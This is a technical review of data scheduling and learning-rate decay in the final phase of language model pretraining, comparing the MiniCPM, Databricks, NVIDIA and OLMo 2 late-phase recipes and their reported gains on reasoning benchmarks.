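# Data scheduling in the final phase of language model pretraining and its effect on reasoning

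## How the last phase of pretraining works

Pretraining is by far the longest stage in building a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. The model trains on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), most of them from web pages. Data scheduling means deciding which text appears at which point in pretraining. Many developers finish pretraining on a smaller corpus that is richer in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, while lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this phase mid-training, in which the data changes but the training objective stays the same. In *Notes on Midtraining*, Wolfe (2026) distinguishes it from continued pretraining, in which a team specialises an existing model, often one built by another group.

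### Prediction, loss and gradient noise

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Pretraining reduces the average loss over the corpus. Perplexity is the exponential of this average and can be read as a number of equally likely choices, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to an even guess among ten tokens.

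Each training step takes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, computes the gradient (the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest) and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Since the batch is only a sample of the corpus, its gradient is off by a random amount, the gradient noise. In simplified form, the update that Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) analyse in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* is

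$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,(\nabla L(\theta_k) + \xi_k)$$

where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, ∇L for the true gradient and ξ for the noise. The noise averages to zero, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size B.

A toy landscape with two coordinates, from *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025), makes the effect of the noise visible:

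$$\ell(x,y) = c(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a(y)\,x^2$$

A simple model of the loss is c(y) + ½ax², where c(y) falls slowly along y and ½ax² rises steeply with x. If the curvature a is constant, each step at learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa and then adds η times the gradient noise. For small steps, these effects balance when ½ax² averages about ησ²/4B, where B is the batch size and σ² is the noise variance for a batch of one. Each step also moves y by η times the slope of c. A high learning rate therefore makes faster progress along y but keeps the loss higher throughout. Cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine tenths of this excess loss but also slows progress along y by the same proportion.

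Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjectured that the loss of real language models has this river-valley shape. The conjecture would explain why the loss stays high under a constant high learning rate and drops sharply as soon as the rate falls. If it is right, much of the drop is progress from earlier steps that oscillation across the valley had hidden. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss traced a valley when they interpolated between two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, and fell smoothly between two from the decay phase. Both results match what the conjecture predicts.

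If learning rate decay works by reducing noise, larger batches should have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues tested this on small models, mostly of 93 and 170 million parameters. The loss curves were nearly identical whether they divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or divided the rate by four and multiplied the batch size by four. Dividing the rate by four alone gave a different curve. This suggests that the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, is what matters late in training. Consistent with this, *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) found that with very large batches, which leave little noise to remove, a constant rate combined with weight averaging generally beat a decaying one on longer runs.

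### The cosine, warmup-stable-decay and linear schedules

Nearly all schedules open with a warmup of W steps, during which the rate climbs in a straight line from zero to its peak. Zhou and colleagues trace the need for it to the steepness of the loss landscape early in training, where large steps cause spikes. After warmup, in a run of T steps, the cosine schedule takes the form given in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026):

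$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi (t-W)}{T-W}\right)$$

In practice the minimum is often a tenth of the peak. The rate falls over nearly the whole run, so the developer has to know T in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD), which Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) named in *MiniCPM*, a report on two small models, avoids that by holding the rate constant until the last D steps:

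$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/W & t < W \\ \eta_{\max} & W \le t \le T-D \\ \eta_{\max}\, f\!\left(\dfrac{t-(T-D)}{D}\right) & t > T-D \end{cases}$$

Here f is any function that falls from 1 to zero or near it. It can be a straight line, f(u) = 1 − u, or the form used in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), f(u) = 1 − √u. The second form halves the rate in the first quarter of the decay. Hu and colleagues found that a decay over 10% of the tokens was enough for a model of 36 million parameters, but 2.5% was not. The shorter decay may have failed because, as in the toy landscape, each step only multiplies the old noise by 1 − ηa, so the noise takes time to die away, and takes longer as η shrinks.

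The linear schedule is the plainest. After warmup the rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the last step:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{T-t}{T-W}$$

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, argue that this is the best choice when training uses the AdamW optimiser, the standard update rule for language models, and there is plenty of data. They start from a textbook bound for simple (convex) problems with a constant rate:

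$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)-L(\theta_*)] \le (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2 + \eta\sigma^2$$

The left side is the expected gap to the best reachable loss, and μ measures curvature. The first term on the right is the remaining effect of the random starting point, which shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The second comes from gradient noise and shrinks only if the learning rate η does. In a longer run, noise is the main limit for a larger share of the steps, so decaying the rate toward zero helps more. With AdamW, there is another reason to decay the rate. The weights amount to a weighted average of all past updates, and under a constant rate the recent updates dominate that average. A falling rate evens out the weighting, so more updates contribute and more of their noise cancels.

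In one comparison, a 610-million-parameter model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with each schedule at its own best peak learning rate. Validation loss was 2.571 for linear decay to zero, 2.574 for cosine decay to zero, 2.590 for cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, and 2.711 for a constant rate. At 80 tokens per parameter, the linear schedule beat the best WSD run by about 0.84%. On very short runs of two tokens per parameter, decay to zero did worse than the milder decay, as expected from the bound.

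These margins are small once the schedule includes some decay, and they do not appear everywhere. For the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a 0.1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens under cosine, linear and WSD schedules and found essentially the same final validation loss. More importantly, the evidence for decay to zero comes from runs on a single corpus, with no late change in the data mixture. When every batch comes from the same mixture, late updates carry no special information, so averaging evenly over many updates loses nothing. Bergsma and colleagues themselves warn that placing the best data in the very last steps of such a decay may be a mistake.

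### How the data changes as the rate falls

The released Index model had a typical training run. After 100 warmup steps, Li and colleagues held the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁴ for most of 2.8 trillion tokens, then lowered it to 5 × 10⁻⁶ over a decay phase of 400 billion tokens. Books, encyclopedias, academic papers and science material made up roughly a tenth of the corpus, and they raised this share substantially once the decay began. In one of two versions, they also mixed in instruction data, which pairs requests with answers.

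A data schedule can be written as a function γ(t), the share of curated tokens in the batch at step t. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) uses this notation for runs that begin with web text and add mathematics later. In the simplest case, γ jumps from 0 to 1 at a chosen step. Many developers instead keep some general text in the mixture, a practice known as replay. The mixture can also change gradually. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the small open model SmolLM2 began with 6 trillion tokens of 90% web text and 10% code, then went through two intermediate mixtures before its last trillion tokens, which were 58% web text, 24% code, 14% mathematics and 4% synthetic textbooks.

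Developers usually describe these late mixtures as "high-quality", a label that covers several properties of a text. Quality is how clean, accurate and well written the text is. Domain is its subject or type, such as mathematics, law or Python code. Difficulty is how hard the text is for a reader or the model. Tu and colleagues describe two usual ways of selecting data, neither of which measures difficulty directly. Developers either sample more from a chosen domain or rate documents with a classifier, such as one that gives higher scores to academic topics and polished prose.

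Difficulty is also distinct from informativeness, the amount a model improves by training on a text. Mo and colleagues do not separate the two when they describe the late phase as a shift toward "more challenging and informative examples". A page of random characters produces a very high loss but teaches the model nothing. A clearly worked arithmetic problem is easy for people but may be just what a small model with weak arithmetic needs. A garbled forum thread on graduate topology is difficult and mathematical but poor in quality. Better test scores from a curated corpus therefore do not show that hard examples caused the gain, since most late mixtures change difficulty, subject matter and quality together. For example, Mo and colleagues report that Yi-Lightning's annealing stage raised the share of high-quality data, with an emphasis on complex reasoning and on languages with little available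 text.

### Composition, placement and step size

In a hypothetical experiment that helps separate the causes, a developer trains five copies of a small model on 100 billion tokens each and scores them out of 100 on arithmetic word problems.

| Run | Tokens | Position of the mathematics | Learning rate after warmup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion web | none | constant | 20 |
| B | 90 billion web, 10 billion mathematics | spread evenly | constant | 32 |
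| C | same as B | last 10 billion tokens | constant | 36 |
| D | same as B | last 10 billion tokens | falls to zero over the last 10 billion | 41 |
| E | same as B | spread evenly | falls to zero over the last 10 billion | 39 |

Runs A and B differ only in which tokens they contain, and the gap of 12 points is the composition effect. Between B and C the tokens are identical and only their timing differs, which gives a placement effect of 4. C and D see the same tokens in the same order under a different learning rate, so the remaining 5 points are a step-size effect. (A change of batch size would count as one too.)

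Run E shows that the effects of data order and learning rate decay interact. Moving the mathematics to the end gains 2 points with the decay, from 39 to 41, but 4 points under a constant rate. The measured size of each effect therefore depends on what the developer holds fixed.

A normal late phase goes from A to D by making three changes together. It adds new tokens, places them at the end of training, and lowers the learning rate while the model trains on them. The developer sees the combined difference of 21 points but cannot tell how much each change contributed. For example, in the last 10% of training for the small European model *MiniLingua* (2025), the learning rate fell linearly to zero while high-quality data made up 30% of the mixture. Its developers attributed the sharp drop in loss to the data. Hu and colleagues had seen an equally abrupt drop in a model where only the learning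 rate changed, so the drop in MiniLingua's loss does not show how much the data contributed.

Li and colleagues ran a partly controlled test. They compared cosine and WSD learning-rate schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated data over the final 10% of training. WSD with the extra curated data had the best average over six tests of knowledge and commonsense, 38.10, while adding the same data under the cosine schedule left the score slightly below plain cosine. The experiment isolates the effect of the learning-rate schedule for a given data mixture. It can't separate the effects of data composition and placement, because raising the curated share late in training changes both which tokens the model sees and when it sees them.

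### The benchmarks, and the training that comes after

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from five public benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH contains much harder problems from high-school competitions. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short Python programs, which are checked with automatic tests. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to chemistry. Hu and colleagues classify it as a test of knowledge, so a higher MMLU score alone is weak evidence of better multi-step reasoning.

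A base model, the model at the end of pretraining, continues text and has had little practice following instructions. Testers therefore often put a few example questions with worked answers in the prompt, followed by the new question, and let the model continue the pattern. A test with five examples is called "5-shot". For MMLU, Li and colleagues used five examples and counted the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. For GSM8K and HumanEval, the model wrote out its answer, and a program extracted and checked it.

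Benchmark scores depend a good deal on the evaluation method. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, Hu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B did better with perplexity scoring, while their own model did slightly better when it wrote its answer directly. They reported the higher score for each model. Comparing runs within one report, under one protocol, is therefore much safer than comparing results across reports.

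Post-training follows pretraining and has two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with good responses, usually computing the loss only on the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, an automatic checker or a model of human preferences scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### Three views of the late phase

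Researchers disagree about how to order data in the final phase. Some, following the two-stage recipe of Hu and colleagues, hold that the best data should come last, when the loss falls fastest and fine-tuning is near. Others object that a falling learning rate wastes late data because each batch changes the weights less. They think developers should design the data and learning-rate schedules together. A third group prefers random order as the safe default because they think the choice of data matters much more than its timing.

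## The case for saving the best data for last

Supporters of late placement claim that good mathematics, code and textbook-style text is scarce compared with web text, that a model partly forgets what it trained on early, that its last updates are the least likely to be overwritten, and that the loss falls fastest while the learning rate decays. If all this is true, a developer with a small stock of excellent text should save it for the decay.

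The usual form of the argument comes from Hu and colleagues, who paired WSD with a new data mixture for the decay phase of the MiniCPM models. They offered two hypotheses for why this should help. First, a model that trains on fine-tuning data while its loss is falling fastest should end with a lower loss on the kind of text it will process in use. Second, WSD lets a developer extend the constant phase indefinitely, so a small curated corpus mixed in from the start would be repeated many times, perhaps with harmful effects. Mo and colleagues add that after trillions of web tokens, a model learns little from one more noisy page, so the remaining steps should go to denser text.

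### Scarce data and repetition

High-quality data is scarce. *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA-led study, lists 6.2 trillion tokens of web text in its corpus but only 161.5 billion of mathematics and 16.7 billion from Wikipedia.

Scarcity alone is not a reason to save data for the end of the run, though. A developer who knows that the run will last a trillion tokens can spread 10 billion tokens of mathematics evenly, at 1% of every batch, without repeating any. Repetition is a concern when the run's length is unknown or the developer wants several passes over the data.

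Training often makes several passes over the best data, and a long learning-rate decay may be a poor time to repeat it. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a constant learning rate with WSD schedules whose decay began at 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of training. The earlier the decay began, the fewer repeats it took before the validation loss started to rise, and the constant rate allowed the most repeats. This may be because the model fits repeated examples more closely at a low rate and memorises their details.

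### What models forget

Direct tests only partly support the forgetting claim. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), a model trained once on a special batch of text, then resumed normal training while researchers repeatedly measured how much of the batch it could still reproduce. Recall fell and then stabilized, settling at a higher level in larger models. This level barely depended on when in the run the batch appeared. Early text therefore leaves a lasting trace, and forgetting should concern developers of small models most.

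Forgetting also depends on how long a model has trained. According to *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), randomly initialized models quickly forgot what they had learned when trained on new material, while pretrained models retained it, and retained it better the longer they had been pretrained. This somewhat supports placing the best data last, since a model near the end of pretraining should retain new material well.

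Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, studied what kind of content models forget. They trained GPT-2 models on about 8 or 13 billion tokens of one general text corpus, then on about 49 billion tokens of another. Perplexity on the first corpus kept improving during training on the second, so it showed no sign of forgetting. They also tested the models on named entities (such as people and places) that were frequent in the first corpus and rare in the second. They measured whether the model could reproduce the 32 tokens that originally followed a mention of the entity, and whether it could produce the name from a context that only implied it. Both scores dropped sharply at the switch to the second corpus and recovered slowly.

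Models gradually forget specific facts but retain general fluency. The case for late placement is mostly about mathematical reasoning and code, and it is unclear whether these are forgotten like facts or retained like fluency. Liao and colleagues deliberately did not study skills because it is hard to define what forgetting a skill would mean.

*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, shows the same effect for exact text. The experiment inserted chosen passages at different phases of training in 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The models could forget passages that appeared only early in training. The paper therefore advises developers to put sensitive text early so that nobody can extract it later. This is the opposite of MiniCPM's advice because the aim here is for the model to forget the text. Again, recalling a passage exactly is different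 from solving a new problem.

### Overwriting and the sudden drop in loss

The claim that the last updates survive best has a simple basis in the river-valley model of the loss, in which each step multiplies x, the distance from the valley floor, by 1 − ηa. An update made k steps before the end therefore keeps this share of its effect on x:

$$(1-\eta a)^k$$

If ηa is 0.01, an update keeps 37% of its effect after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. This assumes a constant learning rate. When the rate falls, the last updates also start out smaller, and opponents of late placement base their objection on this.

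None of the original studies measured which training updates the model retains. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes the advantage of placing data at the very end of training as something developers assume, and reports that under some schedules the model best retains tokens it saw well before the end.

Training also continues after pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested 135-million-parameter models in four pipelines, each with pretraining, a post-training stage and a further round of fine-tuning. Models that had seen some of the post-training data during pretraining kept more of what they learned from it after the last round. The study compared early exposure with no exposure before post-training, so it does not settle whether the data should appear early or late in pretraining.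 But it weakens the idea that models retain the most recent material best.

The loss is known to fall fastest during the learning rate decay, but the implications are less clear. Hu and colleagues measured the largest change to any weight in their 2.4-billion-parameter model and found that it tracked the learning rate closely. The loss hardly fell before the decay, when the weights were changing a lot, then fell quickly during the decay, when they changed little. This is consistent with the decay mainly revealing progress made earlier.

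*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a second example of delayed gains. It compares runs with and without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. When the learning rate decayed over the last 10% of training, the run with weight decay still had the higher loss at the end. With a longer decay phase, its loss ended lower than the other run's. Its advantage dated from early training, but gradient noise had hidden it until the learning rate had been low for long enough. A steep drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning unusually fast from the text it sees at that point. Hu and colleagues were making an assumption when they inferred that the best data should go where loss falls fastest.

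### MiniCPM's change of mixture

The two MiniCPM models have 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters, and each trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. For roughly the first trillion, the learning rate was constant and the mixture was mostly open web corpora in English and Chinese plus code. The rate then fell exponentially, halving about every 5,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens. In this phase, Hu and colleagues kept some of the pretraining data and added instruction datasets such as UltraChat and SlimOrca, along with their own collection of programming questions, school textbooks and exercises.

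To test the change, they ran the decay several times from the same checkpoint of each model, with and without the curated data, and then fine-tuned every version. The scores below are from the fine-tuned models.

| Model and decay-phase data | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4B, pretraining data only | 4 billion | 44.6 | 27.7 | 5.1 | 27.7 | 24.4 |
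| 2.4B, curated data added | 4 billion | 50.9 | 42.3 | 5.4 | 30.4 | 30.3 |
| 1.2B, pretraining data only | 6 billion | 47.9 | 34.2 | 7.9 | 43.9 | 30.5 |
| 1.2B, pretraining data only | 12 billion | 47.9 | 34.4 | 7.3 | 43.9 | 29.8 |
| 1.2B, curated data added | 6 billion | 49.6 | 31.8 | 10.5 | 44.5 | 32.8 |

On GSM8K, the larger model gained 14.6 points but the smaller one lost 2.4. On MATH, the larger model's score barely changed and the smaller one's rose 2.6 points. The most consistent large improvement was on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, where the larger model gained 12.6 points and the smaller one 8.2. One would expect such gains from a mixture that includes school textbooks, and they are weak evidence of better multi-step reasoning.

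The comparison did not hold the tokens from each source fixed. The versions with curated data trained on text that the others never used, or used only in fine-tuning, so the gains come mainly from the different mix of data. The run with 12 billion fine-tuning tokens is a partial control. Doubling the fine-tuning stage did not produce the same gains, which supports the advice of Hu and colleagues to begin specialising a model in the decay phase instead of waiting for fine-tuning. No run spread the curated data evenly over all of pretraining, which would be needed to show that the decay phase is better than an earlier one.

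Later authors often repeated the claim in a stronger form. Tu and colleagues cite MiniCPM as showing that curated data during annealing lets a model reach better optima, which the MiniCPM experiment did not measure. In their Index experiments, Li and colleagues found that late curated data helped under WSD but not under a cosine schedule. They conjecture that a model needs time to adapt after the mixture changes, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for it to do so.

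They also measured the effect of the instruction data alone by running two decay phases of 50,000 steps from the same checkpoint, with identical timing and learning rates. Both phases were richer in books, papers and encyclopedias, but only one included instruction data, at 7%. Adding the instruction data raised MMLU from 43.75 to 51.21, GSM8K from 12.81 to 28.89 and HumanEval from 12.20 to 18.29, but lowered HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, from 63.21 to 57.80. A small amount of question-and-answer text was enough to produce gains as large as those in the MiniCPM table.

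### Upsampling chosen domains at the end

Two months after MiniCPM, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, tested changing the data mix late in training, with no instruction data listed in the new mix. The group, at the data company Databricks, partly wanted a way to compare datasets using less compute. A 7-billion-parameter model needs most of a trillion tokens before it scores above chance on hard benchmarks, so changing the data only in the last stretch avoids most of the compute of a full run.

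The baseline trained on a trillion tokens in fixed proportions: 34% lightly filtered web text, 37% more heavily filtered web text, 22% code and 7% "domain specific" text from single high-quality sources such as Wikipedia. The test run restarted from the baseline's checkpoint at 800 billion tokens and dropped the lightly filtered web text. It trained for the remaining 200 billion tokens on 35% code, 35% domain-specific text and 30% filtered web text, which was kept to avoid too abrupt a shift. GSM8K rose from 14.71 to 22.97, HumanEval from 17.23 to 23.40 and MMLU from 35.69 to 42.59.

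Based on the proportions, domain-specific text rose from about 72 billion to 127 billion tokens over the whole trillion-token run, and code rose from 218 billion to 244 billion. Lightly filtered web text fell from 344 billion to 275 billion. The model that did better was trained on nearly 80% more domain-specific text. Because the experiment changed both the mix of data and its placement in training, it cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

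Blakeney and colleagues tested whether the late mixture would work better for the full run by using it for the last 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of training. MMLU peaked at 10% and their average over 35 tasks peaked at 20%, so they concluded that it would not. That is a fair inference for general ability, but the mathematics and code results point the other way. GSM8K rose at every step, from 16.98 to 20.47, 22.97 and 24.56, and HumanEval also rose, as both would if the model simply benefited from more mathematics and code. They did not rule out that some other fixed mixture could match the late shift.

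Their most telling result on placement came from repeating the 10% version without the mathematical datasets. GSM8K fell to 11.37 and MMLU to 29.71, both below the baseline with no late shift. They took this as evidence of how much those datasets contribute. But the model had already trained on the ordinary mixture, including mathematics, for the first 900 billion tokens, so it missed only about a tenth of the baseline's mathematics. Losing that last tenth hurt more than its size would suggest, which fits the idea that the final stretch counts for more. The evidence is indirect, because removing the mathematics also increased the shares of the other data in the late mixture, and reading comprehension fell just as steeply.

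The learning rate in these runs followed an inverse square root schedule. Unless a final cooldown followed, the rate fell by only about a tenth between 800 billion and a trillion tokens, and little of the gain would have come from the sharp drop in loss that Hu and colleagues wanted to exploit.

### NVIDIA's two-phase blends

Feng and colleagues were the first of the three groups to include a baseline that isolates order. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and cut every source to a fifteenth of its size so that the model would repeat each one about as often as in a planned run of 15 trillion. Their best first-phase blend was 59% web text, 20% code and 2.9% mathematics, and the rest was books, papers and other text. In the second phase, mathematics rose to 24% and web text fell to 31%, all of it from the best-rated pages. The second-phase blend also included 1.3%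 "task data", which is material for supervised fine-tuning.

One baseline drew on each source in proportion to its size. The other used the same weights as the two-phase run but showed the data in random order. The code score averages HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both.

| Run | MMLU | GSM8K | Code | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources in natural proportion | 49.78 | 19.64 | 24.96 | 45.17 |
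| Chosen weights, random order | 56.49 | 30.86 | 35.55 | 51.12 |
| Two phases, second phase the last 30% | 56.58 | 37.98 | 37.01 | 52.28 |
| Two phases, second phase the last 40% | 56.28 | 40.33 | 38.33 | 52.86 |

Choosing better data weights, without any ordering, raised GSM8K by 11 points and code by nearly as much. This composition effect accounts for most of the average gain. The two-phase order then added 7.1 to 9.5 points on GSM8K, 1.5 to 2.8 on code, and nothing on MMLU.

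The range reflects an inconsistency in the study. The main text compares the random-order baseline with the 40% run and states that the two share the same weights, but the appendix compares the same baseline scores with the 30% run. The two phases have different blends, so the 40% run, with its longer second phase, uses about 113 billion tokens of mathematics, while the 30% run uses about 92 billion. The baseline can match only one of them. If it matches the 30% run, part of the 40% run's extra gain comes from its different data mix. Either way, a placement effect remains, nearly all of it on grade-school word problems.

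Some of that may come from text that closely resembles the test. In a side experiment on a different blend, Feng and colleagues devoted 2% of the late phase to synthetic problems modelled on GSM8K's training set. The GSM8K score rose from 22.59 to 35.56, while MMLU and code scores did not move.

Feng and colleagues also tested ten pairings of first and second blends, all with a second phase lasting 30% of training. GSM8K scores ranged from 36.62 to 39.80, compared with 23.43 when the best first blend continued to the end, so the exact recipe mattered far less than having a late blend rich in mathematics and code. More passes over the mathematics during the second phase helped only slightly, raising the score from 36.47 with one pass to 37.98 with eight. GSM8K was 33.13 with a second phase of 10% of training, 40.16 with 20%, 37.98 with 30%, 40.33 with 40% and 37.68 with 50%. These ups and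 downs suggest that differences of two or three points are within the noise. Feng and colleagues chose 40%, twice the maximum that Blakeney and colleagues recommended.

They compared linear and cosine decay of the learning rate over a second phase of 10%, each ending at either zero or 1% of the initial rate. Average scores for the four versions ranged only from 46.08 to 46.34. They chose cosine decay and stopped at 1% to leave room for post-training. In every version the rate began to fall as soon as the second phase began, so the test cannot show whether the late data would have done better if the rate had stayed high for longer.

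The two-phase blend also worked at larger scale. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 64.82 on GSM8K when trained on 15 trillion tokens from the full corpus, and a 25-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens reached 59.14. Neither run was compared with one that used the same data in random order, so the evidence for the placement effect comes from a single model size and token budget.

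### Later tests with the same data

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order more cleanly in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*. They trained small models, from 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on the same web documents in different orders, using existing scores for each document's educational value. Runs that ended on high-scoring documents consistently beat random order, with a sharp rise in accuracy near the end. Runs that ended on low-scoring documents usually did worse than random order, and runs that only began with high-scoring documents were about level with it. Because every run used the same documents, these differences come from their order.

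Dai and colleagues nevertheless warn against sorting a corpus strictly from low to high scores, because the model may forget basic material it never sees again. Their best ordering rises in score overall but keeps returning to lower-scoring documents, and it shuffles neighbouring documents to keep each batch varied. Most late-phase recipes keep general text in the mixture for a similar reason, as Tu and colleagues explain.

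Small models may have trouble with late data for another reason. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports a "primacy bias", in which training on early data leaves a model less able to fit different data later. The proposed cause is that a small model has already used its parameters to fit the early text. Late placement would then harm a small model more than a large one.

The result also depends on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* held total compute and the number of mathematics tokens fixed. Putting all the mathematics last gave the lowest final loss on mathematics when the learning rate was constant, but not when it decayed throughout.

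The practice was already standard when these controlled tests appeared. Mo and colleagues list more than a dozen models with such a late phase, including OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

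## Late-phase data recipes and the reasoning gains they report

Readers can follow OLMo 2's late phase step by step because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the model's training data, logs and intermediate checkpoints along with its weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

The 7-billion-parameter model first trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of them from web pages. Mathematical web pages and proof code made up 24 billion tokens, or 0.6%. The learning rate rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell along a cosine curve planned for 5 trillion tokens. Ai2 stopped following the curve at about 4 trillion, when the rate was roughly a fifth of its peak, and lowered it linearly to zero over another 50 billion tokens from a new mixture called Dolmino. The team ran this stage three times from the same checkpoint,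 with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged the final weights. For each of the two larger models, it averaged four such runs, three of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion.

### What Dolmino contains

Web text that scored well on two quality classifiers makes up 47% of the 50-billion-token mixture. Mathematics makes up 21%, Flan (a collection of instruction tasks with answers) 17%, Wikipedia and Wikibooks 7%, academic papers 6%, and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums 2.5%. The mixture contains almost no source code.

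Most of the mathematics is synthetic. The largest source, at 6.5 billion tokens, began as 11 million word problems in the style of GSM8K, with short Python programs as answers. Walsh and colleagues kept the problems whose code ran and wrote the value of each variable next to the line that computed it. A language model then rewrote the results as prose, such as a worked solution or a conversation between two students. Another 3.9 billion tokens come from synthetic textbooks. A much smaller set of 28 million tokens targets particular weaknesses and includes bare arithmetic such as 77 × 14 = 1078 and 7,924 GSM8K training problems with the numbers changed. The mixture also includes the original GSM8K training set.

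Each late run thus includes about 10 billion tokens of mathematics in the last 1.3% of training, compared with 24 billion in all earlier training.

### Testing sources with microanneals

Repeating the full late phase for every candidate dataset takes too much compute, so Walsh and colleagues used short versions of it called "microanneals". They mixed a mathematics source with web text, usually in about equal amounts, and continued training the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on the mixture while the learning rate fell to zero. Nineteen microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than three full runs would use.

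They scored each one on 200 GSM8K test questions and kept the other 1,119 for the final evaluation.

| Data in the microanneal | Total tokens | GSM8K (200 questions) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint before the late phase) | none | 28.5 | 59.8 |
| Small mathematics set, 35% of the mixture | 0.58 billion | 63.5 | 60.1 |
| Same set, about 12% of the mixture | 1.72 billion | 61.0 | 60.9 |
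| Same set, two copies | 0.80 billion | 66.0 | 60.3 |
| Same set, four copies | 1.57 billion | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Synthetic word problems, answers in code | 3.17 billion | 25.0 | 60.4 |
| Synthetic word problems, rewritten in prose | 6.40 billion | 65.5 | 61.4 |

The small mathematics set had only about 200 million tokens, one for every 20,000 in pretraining, yet it more than doubled the score. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from so little text. More plausibly, it could already do some of the working, and the new data taught it to lay out an answer in the form the test expects. The last two rows support this. Word problems with answers in code slightly lowered the score, while a prose version of the same material raised it by 37 points. (The prose run was also twice as long.)

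Walsh and colleagues concluded that repeating scarce data a few times helps, based on the rows with extra copies. The scores of 63.5, 66.0 and 65.0 are too close to support that conclusion, because the standard error on 200 questions is more than 3 points near a score of 65. The effects of adding the mathematics and of rewriting it are about ten times as large as this error.

### Testing the peak learning rate

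If a high learning rate only hides progress behind gradient noise, a model trained at a higher rate should gain more when the rate falls. Walsh and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model with peak rates of 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10⁻⁴. They also tried 30 × 10⁻⁴, but the loss spiked during warmup and never fully recovered. Higher rates gave a lower loss at first, but lower rates then overtook them. For the two lowest rates, the crossover came well after 200 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have favored the wrong rate.

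The team then took each model at 300 billion tokens and lowered its learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. The four runs finished with nearly the same training loss, because those with higher rates improved more during the decay and roughly made up for having been behind before it. Their average scores on nine multiple-choice tasks ranged from 62.5 to 64.1.

In a final test, two models trained for 2 trillion tokens with peak learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, then for 100 billion curated, high-quality tokens as the rate fell to zero. Their multiple-choice averages were 73.8 and 73.9, but the model with the higher peak rate scored 2.8 points more on GSM8K. This may be because its decay started from a higher rate, so each batch of late mathematics data changed the weights more. Such an effect would not show up in the multiple-choice average, since the late mixture targeted mathematics.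 But this is a single pair of runs, and GSM8K has little more than a thousand test questions, so a gap of this size can arise by chance. Walsh and colleagues say the result needs more study.

### OLMo 2 before and after

Ai2 also trained a 1-billion-parameter version, with a single late run and no averaging. All four sizes improved far more on word problems than on MMLU's exam questions. The smallest gained 17.4 points on MMLU, where it had started close to the 25% expected from guessing.

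| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.3 | 43.8 | 26.9 | 44.3 |
| 7B | 24.1 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| 13B | 37.3 | 75.1 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
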